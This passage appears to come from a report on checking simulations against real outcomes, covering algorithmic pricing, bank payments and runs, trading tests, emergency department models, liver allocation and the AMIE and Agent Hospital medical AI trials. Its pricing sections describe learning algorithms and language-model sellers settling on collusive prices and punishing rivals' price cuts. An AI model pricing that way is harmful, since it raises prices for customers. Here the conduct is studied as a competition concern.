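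Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. They were then almost 40% higher than in markets where no station had adopted. Bichler and colleagues' review gives 28% for markets with two stations, a figure from an earlier version of the study.

The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations predict demand, it should also have benefited stations with no rivals and sole adopters in two-station markets. Where every station had adopted it, stations also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase, which resembles the punishment in the simulation.

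### What the agreement leaves open

The simulation and the field study both show that prices can rise when all competitors use pricing software. They do not establish that the same process caused both results, because Assad and colleagues never observed the stations' algorithms. According to Clark and Ershov, developers advertise software that learns from the results of its own prices but reveal little about how it works. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

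In the simulation, each seller has its own program. Rival petrol stations may have bought theirs from the same supplier, which could then use data from all its customers to coordinate prices. Harrington (2024) reports that German stations widely adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. The appropriate remedy depends on whether separate programs have learned to punish price cuts or a shared supplier is coordinating its customers, and margins alone cannot show which has happened.

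Software may also raise prices without learning. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that fast, automatic pricing can support high prices because each company knows its rival will react at once. In the paper's model, prices can rise for every seller even if only one has the faster technology. The German study found no increase after partial adoption, which counts against this one-seller case as an explanation, but the model's result for markets where every company has fast software fits the data.

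The sizes of the two effects cannot be compared directly either. When the simulated sellers settled on a common price, it was most often 1.78, where the margin over cost is about 65% higher than at 1.47. The difference between this figure and the 40% found in Germany is not a transfer gap, because Calvano and colleagues did not fit their demand and costs to petrol stations, and the real stations may not have been fully competitive before 2017. The field study supports the direction of the simulated effect and its dependence on the rivals' software, but not its size.

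### Exploration and updating

Several researchers suspect that simulated collusion is a by-product of how Q-learning works. The program updates its estimate only for the price it charged. If it tried a low price during a price war and earned little, its estimate for that price may stay low long after conditions have changed. According to Bichler and colleagues' review, Asker and colleagues found that the outcome depends on this updating rule, while Abada and colleagues found no collusion when the programs explored enough. A program that also calculates what its other prices would have earned colludes much less.

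*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) shows how high prices can arise between programs that have no information that a rival exists. The programs use bandit algorithms, which choose among a few actions and learn only from their own payoffs. Suppose two identical programs with no randomness choose between prices of 1.47 and 1.93 in the market described earlier. They always make the same choice, so each earns a profit of 0.22 at the low price and 0.34 at the high one. Both settle on 1.93, and neither ever records the profit of 0.37 it would earn by charging 1.47 while its rival charged 1.93.

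Douglas and colleagues prove that, in the long run, two programs that never stop making random choices do not settle on the high price. Two programs whose randomness fades sometimes do, and two identical deterministic programs always do. A ban on using competitors' prices, which some economists have proposed, would not prevent this outcome, because these programs never receive those prices.

Mixing algorithms can also keep prices from staying high. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) tested several bandit algorithms that companies could plausibly use for pricing in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*. Prices stayed high only when a few sellers all used the same version of certain algorithms. When sellers used different algorithms, prices quickly returned to the competitive equilibrium.

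One reply to the criticism is that companies choose how much their programs explore, and would not choose a setting that destroys their own profits. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) adds this choice to the model. Two companies each pick a fixed exploration rate, then let their Q-learning programs play. Conjeaud proves that in every equilibrium both companies earn more than under ordinary competition. Exploring more than the rival lets a company undercut it more often, so both tend to explore too much, which reduces collusion without eliminating it.

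This counters the claim that more exploration would solve the problem, but only for two companies that use Q-learning and care solely about average profit in the very long run. It does not address the evidence on mixed algorithms. Bichler and colleagues also point out in their review that there is little sign that companies widely use Q-learning for pricing.

The mechanism behind high prices matters for a forecast, even though customers pay the same whether the programs punish undercutting or just fail to discover it. High prices that depend on both programs making the same choices may disappear when one company changes supplier, while prices that depend on punishment may return once the programs have adapted to each other.

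### Markets of different language models

A company can use a language model to set its prices, and its competitors may use models from other developers. Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (October 2026) tested such markets with the cheapest models from four developers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Lee used Calvano and colleagues' demand formula but with four sellers, which lowers the competitive price to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price to 2.05. Each model was given the last 20 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, and was told to maximise long-run profit. The models could not communicate with each other.

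Lee ran each market 20 times for 200 periods. The table gives the profit gain Δ over the last 50 periods. For mixed markets, it also gives the Δ predicted by averaging the single-model results. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 periods.

| Sellers | Δ (%) | Expected from averaging (%) | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 79 | – | 1.91 | 19 |
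| 4 Gemini | 72 | – | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 24 | – | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −15 | – | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 92 | 76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 73 | 48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 33 | 52 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 35 | 29 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −4 | 32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −11 | 4 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2 | 40 | 1.41 | 5 |

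A low Δ does not always mean that sellers are competing. The GPT sellers mostly drifted to prices so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, which hurt both sellers and customers. An authority that looked only at profits would have mistaken this for a competitive market.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Across all runs, Δ averaged 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one of each model had the clearest drop, but on Lee's main test none of the seven differences from the expected average remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Results could also change from one day to the next, as when Δ for Gemini and GPT averaged 5% in the first ten runs and 65% in ten more the following day.

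The opening price may explain much of the pattern. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. They lowered their prices in the first 30 periods and then largely stopped reacting, so prices stayed where the decline had ended. Bandit algorithms kept adjusting, which may be why mixing them restored competition and mixing language models did not. Real sellers, however, already have a price when they switch to a language model, so a forecast of the switch should start from current prices.

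In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, DeepSeek profited more than Gemini, which kept prices high. DeepSeek charged 1.79 on average and Gemini 1.85. The lower price won DeepSeek more customers, and Gemini seldom responded to a price cut once the market had settled. An investigator who looked for the most profitable seller would therefore have identified DeepSeek, the follower, rather than Gemini.

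Lee used one prompt and the models' lowest reasoning settings, and cites earlier work showing that small changes in wording affect how much such models collude. The study does not compare its results with a real market. The results still show that a developer who tests a pricing model only against copies of itself cannot assume that the prices will carry over to a market with other models. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of petrol stations' software, which modellers could also use to decide which combinations to simulate.

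### Payments between banks

In many systems for large payments, each payment settles separately, and only if the paying bank has enough money at that moment. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B £100 million, B owes Bank C £100 million, and C owes A £100 million, but each has only £20 million available. No bank can pay, although their debts cancel out. If the central bank lends A £80 million for a few minutes, A can pay B, B can pay C, and C can pay A, which then repays the loan. A program that settles all three payments together would make the loan unnecessary.

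A simulator can calculate these effects accurately from a real day's payments because the effects follow from the system's rules. How banks will respond to a new rule is harder to predict. As in the two-bank payment example, each bank's best time to pay depends on when it expects the others to pay. If banks learn that the new program clears queues with little money, they may keep less money available or send payments later. A simulation that replays last year's payments at their recorded times leaves out both responses and may overstate the benefit.

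The central bank can check such a forecast after the change, because it records when each payment arrives and how much money each bank holds. It should compare these payment times and balances with the simulated ones, as well as comparing the total delay, because errors can cancel out in the total.

### Runs and contagion

Simulations of bank runs need a model of the bank's assets as well as its depositors. Suppose a bank owes depositors £100 million and has £20 million in cash and £85 million in loans. If it has to sell loans quickly, it gets only 75% of their value. Withdrawals of £20 million use up the cash but cause no loss. Withdrawals of £50 million force the bank to sell loans worth £40 million to raise the other £30 million. It then has £45 million in loans and owes £50 million, so the remaining depositors have good reason to withdraw their money too.

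The bank can compare simulated withdrawals with real ones on ordinary days. But if real withdrawals have never exceeded £20 million, its records contain no evidence about what depositors do once the bank starts losing money. Records from banks that did suffer runs are more relevant, but their customers may have had different deposit insurance or heard the news more slowly. Simulations that use language models as depositors would need the same comparison with real withdrawals.

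Contagion simulations follow losses from one bank to the next. Suppose Bank A fails and repays nothing. Bank B had lent it £8 million but has only £5 million of capital, the amount it can lose before it fails. Bank C had lent B £6 million and has £7 million of capital. A model that includes only the loans predicts that B fails and C survives. But suppose B's failure also leads to a forced sale of bonds that lowers their price by 5%. If C holds £40 million of the same bonds, it loses another £2 million, which brings its total loss to £8 million, and it fails too.

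Supervisors can verify the loans and bond holdings from banks' accounts. They have much less evidence about behaviour, such as whether C would stop lending to B at the first rumour of trouble. Past crises are an imperfect test because governments and central banks often intervene. As with the electricity market reform, the modeller has to include these interventions in the simulation before comparing its results with what happened.

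### Testing a trading algorithm before it goes live

In the European Union, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 governs how investment firms test trading algorithms. As adopted, it requires a firm to test an algorithm in an environment separate from its live trading and to check that its systems work with those of the trading venue. The tests must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working when markets are under stress. Before deployment, the firm must set limits on the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it uses. Every year, the firm must test whether its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months.

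Firms often backtest a trading strategy by running it on recorded prices. Like shadow running on the Tennessee highway, this leaves out how others would have responded. Suppose an algorithm buys 1,000 shares a minute for five minutes, and the record shows a price of €10.00 throughout, then €10.015 when it sells. The backtest reports a profit of €75 on 5,000 shares. If each purchase in a live market raises the next price by one cent, the algorithm pays €10.02 per share on average. If that increase fades and the algorithm still sells at €10.015, it loses €25.

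Recorded prices are even less informative about disorderly trading, which usually involves several firms. Suppose ten funds use similar algorithms. The first sells when the price has fallen by 2%, the second at 2.5%, and so on up to 6.5%, and each sale lowers the price by another 0.5% of its original level. An initial fall of 2% then sets off all ten sales, and the price ends 7% down. If the record contains a day when the price fell by 2% and recovered, each fund's own backtest shows at most one sale and no crash.

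A simulated market with other traders can reproduce both effects, but the result depends on how those traders behave. If they always buy after a small fall, the crash does not occur. The firm should therefore vary how many other traders use similar strategies and how quickly buyers withdraw. The limits that the regulation requires at deployment reduce the damage from a mistake, but they can also make it harder to notice. An algorithm that buys only 100 shares at a time may hardly move the price, so a profitable trial at that size is weak evidence of how it will perform when the firm raises the limit to 5,000.

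## Hospitals and clinics

Hospitals can check a simulation more easily than banks can, because overcrowding is far more common than bank runs. Hospital records also show when patients arrived, how long they waited and what treatment they had. Even so, few published emergency department models come with a report of what happened when a hospital acted on them.

### One doctor and five patients

*Patient flow within UK emergency departments* (Mohiuddin, Busby and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 21 computer models, 19 of which used discrete-event simulation. This method treats a department as a network of queues and activities, such as blood tests, X-rays and treatment. The simulator jumps from one event to the next. When a patient arrives, it assigns a free doctor or adds the patient to a queue, and when a treatment ends, the doctor takes the next patient.

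Suppose a single doctor treats five patients, either in order of arrival or by taking minor problems first. Waits are in minutes.

| Patient | Problem | Arrives | Treatment | Wait, in order of arrival | Wait, minor problems first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Major | 9:00 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Major | 9:10 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| C | Minor | 9:15 | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| D | Major | 9:40 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| E | Minor | 10:00 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
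| Average | | | | 17 | 11 |

Taking minor problems first cuts the average wait by six minutes, but B and D, who have more serious problems, each wait ten minutes longer.

A full model includes nurses, scanners and beds, draws arrival and treatment times at random from patterns in the hospital's records, and repeats the simulated period many times. *Application of Queuing Analytic Theory to Decrease Waiting Times in Emergency Department* (Lam and Ong, 2013) discusses a model of a department in Tehran with 38 beds and about 50,000 patients a year, or 5.7 an hour. The average number of occupied beds is arrivals per hour multiplied by the average stay in hours. If every patient needed a bed, an average stay of 5 hours would fill about 29 beds and a stay of 6.5 hours would fill 37. A delay of an hour and a half in moving patients to a ward could therefore leave the department almost full with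 no change in arrivals or staff, and a model that leaves out the wards would not show this effect.

### Three forecasts that hospitals acted on

Of the 21 British studies, 17 included some form of validation. The modellers asked staff whether the results looked reasonable, compared them with real data, or did both. Only three studies reported that a hospital had made the changes the simulation supported.

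In one, Maull and colleagues simulated "see and treat", in which staff assess and treat minor problems in a single step. The model forecast that the share of patients who stayed longer than four hours would fall from 13.2% to 3.4%. It fell to 1.4%, so the forecast underestimated the improvement, with a transfer gap of two percentage points. However, more patients with major problems waited between three and four hours. As in the example with five patients, the average improved while some of the sicker patients waited longer, which checking only the four-hour figure would have missed.

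The fall may also have had other causes. From 2004 to 2010, the national target allowed only 2% of patients to stay longer than four hours. The hospital's 1.4% is just inside that limit, so its staff may have been working to meet the target.

In another study, a hospital adopted a new staff roster based on simulation results. Patients' average time in the department fell from 100 to 94 minutes for minor problems and from 200 to 195 for major ones. After adjustment for other factors, the fall for minor problems was 16 minutes, so the estimated benefit depends heavily on the adjustment. The third study used a general model from the Department of Health, but other changes took place at the same time, and nobody could isolate the effect of the changes based on the model.

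Hospitals probably use such models more often than three times in 21. Mohiuddin and colleagues note that papers often appear before a hospital has acted, and that hospitals do not publish all their work. But the published successes may also be a favourable sample, because researchers have more reason to report a forecast that came true.

Hospitals would also struggle to rerun many of these models. Twelve of the 21 studies did not state the length of the simulated period, the number of runs, or the warm-up period that lets queues form before measurement begins. *Simulation as a tool to model potential workflow enhancements* reviewed 18 models of radiotherapy treatment and found that the studies met 63.6% of a reporting checklist on average. An earlier review of 211 discrete-event simulations found almost the same figure, 63.7%.

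### When transplant centres change what they accept

Patients in a queue have little influence on an emergency department's rules, but transplant centres can undo the intended effect of an allocation rule by declining organs. Policymakers in the United States have used the liver simulated allocation model (LSAM) to compare organ allocation rules.

*Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation* explains how LSAM works. Patients join a simulated waiting list, and their health changes in line with historical data. When a liver becomes available, the model ranks the candidates according to the rule under test. An acceptance function, estimated from past decisions, gives the probability that an offer is accepted. After a transplant, the model draws a survival time for the organ and uses it to determine when the patient might die or rejoin the list. Policymakers can compare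 deaths, the distances livers travel, and how ill patients are at the time of transplant in different parts of the country.

The rule for allocating donor livers changed in February 2020. *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists* describes the old system, which allocated livers within 11 regions, and its replacement, acuity circles, which uses concentric circles around the donor's hospital. The new system was meant to reduce regional differences in how ill patients had to be before they received a liver.

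The acceptance function is a weak point when a rule changes how far livers travel. Suppose a new rule offers 1,000 livers first to very ill patients 400 miles away and then, if their centres decline, to less ill patients 50 miles away. Suppose also that centres used to accept 20% of distant offers and 60% of nearby ones. The table shows what happens if the new rule leads them to accept 50% of distant offers.

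| | Forecast with past acceptance | Outcome with new acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Distant transplants | 200 | 500 |
| Nearby transplants | 480 | 300 |
| Average distance | 153 miles | 269 miles |

*Heterogeneous donor circles* identifies a weakness in LSAM that makes its forecast wrong even though the model has the right donors, patients and rule. LSAM's acceptance function is based on data from a period when livers were seldom shared widely, so distance is more strongly linked to acceptance than it might be under a new rule. The function also ignores how many organs are available. A centre that starts to receive more offers might become more selective, which would lower acceptance rather than raise it. Lucas's objection about investors applies here too, because surgeons may also change their behaviour when the rule changes.

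The effect may also vary by location. A circle of 150 nautical miles around Philadelphia covers the whole mid-Atlantic region, while the same circle around Salt Lake City covers mostly sparsely populated land. Offers would change very differently for centres in the two cities, and a single national acceptance function could hide that difference.

Livers did travel further after the change. *Changing Dynamics in Liver Allocation* reports that national sharing rose by 558%, while regional sharing rose by only 4%. Total transplants increased and waiting times fell overall. But these figures do not show how accurate LSAM's forecasts were, because the number of donors also changed and the Covid-19 pandemic began to disrupt hospitals within weeks of the new rule.

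As with the electricity market reform, a fair test would use the actual conditions after the change, here the real donors and patients. The modellers would run LSAM once with the old acceptance function and once with one estimated from the new decisions. If only the second run matched the real outcomes, the centres' behaviour would explain the error. If neither did, the modellers would have to look for another cause, such as how they had modelled patients' health.

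### Simulated doctors who practise on simulated patients

Patient-flow and transplant models take doctors' medical skill as given. *Agent Hospital* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to improve it through simulation. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing built a virtual hospital where language models play all the patients, nurses and doctors. It has 32 departments and covers 339 diseases. The simulated doctors learn in four steps:

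1. The program chooses a disease. A language model, guided by medical reference material, writes a patient's age, history, symptoms and test results, and another agent checks them.
2. The simulated doctor receives the patient's details but not the name of the disease. It looks up similar cases and its own earlier rules, then makes a decision, such as a diagnosis.
3. If the decision is correct, the doctor adds the case to its library.
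4. If the decision is wrong, the doctor compares it with the correct answer, writes a rule to avoid the mistake and tries again. It keeps the rule only if the second attempt succeeds.

The underlying language model never changes, so all the improvement comes from the stored cases and rules. With GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old, accuracy on simulated patients with rheumatic heart disease rose from 9% to 82%. In the respiratory department, accuracy started at about 66% and improved fastest over the first 10,000 patients.

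Li and colleagues also report what they call a real-world evaluation, in which practice on simulated patients raised GPT-4o's score on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, from 88.2% to 92.2%. This is evidence that such practice transfers to a written exam. However, exam questions already contain the relevant facts, so they don't test whether a model can obtain them, as a doctor must, from someone who may forget, misunderstand or leave things out.

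The mix of simulated patients can also mislead a doctor who learns from past cases. Suppose a set of symptoms occurs in 80% of people with a rare disease and 10% of people with a common one. If the simulation contains equal numbers of each, a patient with these symptoms has an 89% chance of having the rare disease. If the common disease is 50 times as frequent in a real clinic, the chance is 14%. Modellers can choose the mix of patients in Agent Hospital, so they could correct this, but only if they know how common each disease is among the clinic's patients.

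TechNode's *Tsinghua University launches AI driven hospital to train next gen doctors* (2025) reports that the university began moving the system into real clinics in April 2025, starting at Beijing Tsinghua Changgung Hospital in general practice, ophthalmology, radiology and respiratory care. *Tsinghua's AI healthcare system test bridges hope and caution amid global scrutiny* (Wei, 2026) reports that it was on trial in six Beijing hospitals by February 2026. One 80-year-old patient used it at home before a visit to enter her symptoms and upload past prescriptions.

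The most specific claim about the system's effect comes from a company that grew out of the Tsinghua research. In *多智能体协同生态系统将构建医生分身智能体*, a Chinese news report on the company's product launch, Ma (2026) says that 18 outpatient departments at Changgung were testing the system by July 2026 and more than 40 doctors used it routinely. Ma also reports that its MedQA accuracy was above 96% and that doctors' efficiency, measured by the length of outpatient visits, had risen by 30%.

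The 30% figure could mean that a ten-minute task now takes seven minutes, or that doctors see 30% more patients in the same time, which would cut a ten-minute visit to 7.7 minutes. The report mentions no comparison group, and the doctors who routinely use a new system may be the ones it suits best. A measure of time also cannot show whether diagnoses became more accurate or patients recovered faster.

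### AMIE with actors and with patients

Google has published more detailed clinical evidence on AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a language-model system that questions patients and suggests diagnoses. Its developers refined it using doctors' feedback and conversations with simulated patients. In tests with trained actors, earlier versions matched or outperformed primary care doctors, but the doctors had to communicate by typing, which they don't usually do with patients.

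*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) suggests that this restriction mattered. In a pilot with patient actors, an automated grader scored how well AMIE and the doctors took a medical history.

| | AMIE | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 78.3% | 57.5% |
| Audio | 78.3% | 77.5% |
| Video and audio | 81.7% | 72.5% |

AMIE led by 21 points when everyone typed, by less than one point with audio alone, and by 9 points with video and audio. The margins of error were around ten points either way, so the exact differences are uncertain. For clinical reasoning and diagnosis, AMIE scored higher in all three formats, by 10 to 21 points.

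*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. Patients with an urgent but non-emergency problem exchanged messages with AMIE up to five days before their appointment, while a doctor watched over a video link. AMIE suggested possible diagnoses for the patients to discuss, and the clinic sent the transcript and a summary to the doctor they were due to see.

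One hundred patients completed the conversation, and the supervising doctors never had to stop one for safety reasons. By the formula for clean runs, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. Supervisors stepped in with comments three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The study excluded pregnant patients, mental-health complaints and anyone whom clinic staff had judged to need emergency care. It therefore did not test whether AMIE would recognise a real emergency and send the patient to hospital.

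Researchers checked AMIE's suggestions against the patients' records eight weeks after the appointment. For the 98 patients who attended, the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases, among the first three suggestions in 75%, and first in 56%. In a blinded comparison, evaluators found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in the quality of their lists of diagnoses or the safety of their treatment plans. They rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

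The doctors had advantages in this comparison, because they could examine the patient, consult the medical record and read AMIE's transcript. But the reference diagnosis may have favoured AMIE. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, and the doctor who made it might already have seen AMIE's list. If the list influenced the doctor, AMIE would get credit for agreeing with its own suggestion. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in these cases, which is consistent with such a bias, but the difference was not significant.

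Patients also trusted AMIE less than actors did. Fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy, and Brodeur and colleagues report that these results were consistently worse than in simulation. This is likely because actors reveal only an invented history and have nothing to lose if it leaks.

The live study also ran into problems that would not arise in most simulations. After 50 conversations, AMIE had become so slow that the researchers replaced its underlying model with a faster one, and the results therefore combine two systems. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records, and staff had to email each transcript to the doctor. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, doctors said they had not had a chance to read the transcript.

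### Why an accurate diagnosis may not improve care

The Boston study had no group of patients who went without AMIE, so it cannot show whether AMIE improved care. In the 44 surveys from doctors who had not reported missing the transcript, 75% said it had helped them prepare and 57% thought it had changed what they did, though neither figure shows that the change was for the better.

A correct suggestion from AMIE may not benefit the patient. Suppose that without AMIE, doctors would miss the right diagnosis in 100 of 1,000 patients. These are probably difficult cases, so AMIE might list the right diagnosis in only 60 of them, even if it does so for 90% of patients overall. If doctors read 73% of the transcripts and act on half of the useful suggestions, about 22 patients benefit. The doctors also read the transcripts of 657 of the other 900 patients. If an irrelevant suggestion leads to a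 needless test in 5% of those cases, about 33 patients have one. Whether AMIE does more good than harm then depends on how serious the missed diseases and the needless tests are, which no measure of diagnostic accuracy includes.

People who use a language model without a doctor have to manage more of these steps themselves. Bean and colleagues studied how well language models help the public with medical decisions, comparing benchmarks and simulated patients with real participants. Their conclusion is the study's title, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. *MedDialBench* (2026), which tests models on simulated patients who behave in difficult ways, cites the study.

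Two ordinary habits, leaving out symptoms and not following advice, could produce such a result. Suppose a model gives the right advice 95% of the time when it knows all the symptoms and 50% of the time when an important one is missing. If 40% of users leave out an important symptom, the advice is right 77% of the time. If 20% of the people who receive good advice do not follow it, only 62% of users end up doing the right thing because of the model. In a simulation where patients report every symptom and follow every instruction, the figure would be 95%.

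AMIE reduces the first of these losses by asking follow-up questions and summarising what patients have told it, so that they can correct mistakes. The Boston patients also saw a doctor afterwards. Their results are therefore weak evidence about people who describe their symptoms to a general chatbot and decide for themselves whether to go to hospital.

### What a hospital has to measure in a live trial

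A simulation can include doctors who follow advice too readily, but the modeller has to choose how often they do so. Some of the Boston supervisors warned about overreliance and about anchoring, the tendency to stick to the first diagnosis suggested. A hospital can measure both by having doctors record a diagnosis before and after they read the system's list. If doctors correct 35 wrong diagnoses in 1,000 after reading the list but replace 20 right ones with wrong ones, accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points, but 20 patients are worse off. Recording a diagnosis first may also make doctors less likely to change their minds, so the hospital should compare them with colleagues who read the list without doing so.

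Staff workarounds can be hard to detect because the software's records may not show them. Suppose a triage program will not assign a bed until a nurse enters a pain score, and on a busy night the nurses enter 5 for everyone. The records would show that staff followed the procedure, but the program would be ranking patients on made-up scores. To detect this, the hospital would need someone to watch the work or compare the scores with doctors' later notes.

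Staff also decide what to do with any time they save. Doctors in Boston said AMIE let them spend more of the visit on counselling and on managing the illness. This may be good for patients, but a patient-flow model that assumed shorter visits would wrongly forecast shorter queues. The hospital should therefore measure waiting times directly instead of calculating them from the time saved on one task.

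Supervision may also affect how patients behave, and an ordinary clinic would not have a doctor watching every conversation. Brodeur and colleagues suspect that patients who knew they were being observed were less likely to challenge AMIE with things they had read online. A hospital could withdraw supervision in stages and check whether conversations change.

Measuring the effect on care requires a comparison group and many more patients than the Boston study had. In the example with 1,000 patients, AMIE reduced missed diagnoses from 10% to about 7.8%. A trial would need about 2,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Assigning whole clinics to use AMIE or go without it would keep doctors from carrying habits learned from AMIE into the comparison group, but the trial would then need even more patients, because patients at the same clinic tend to have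 similar outcomes.
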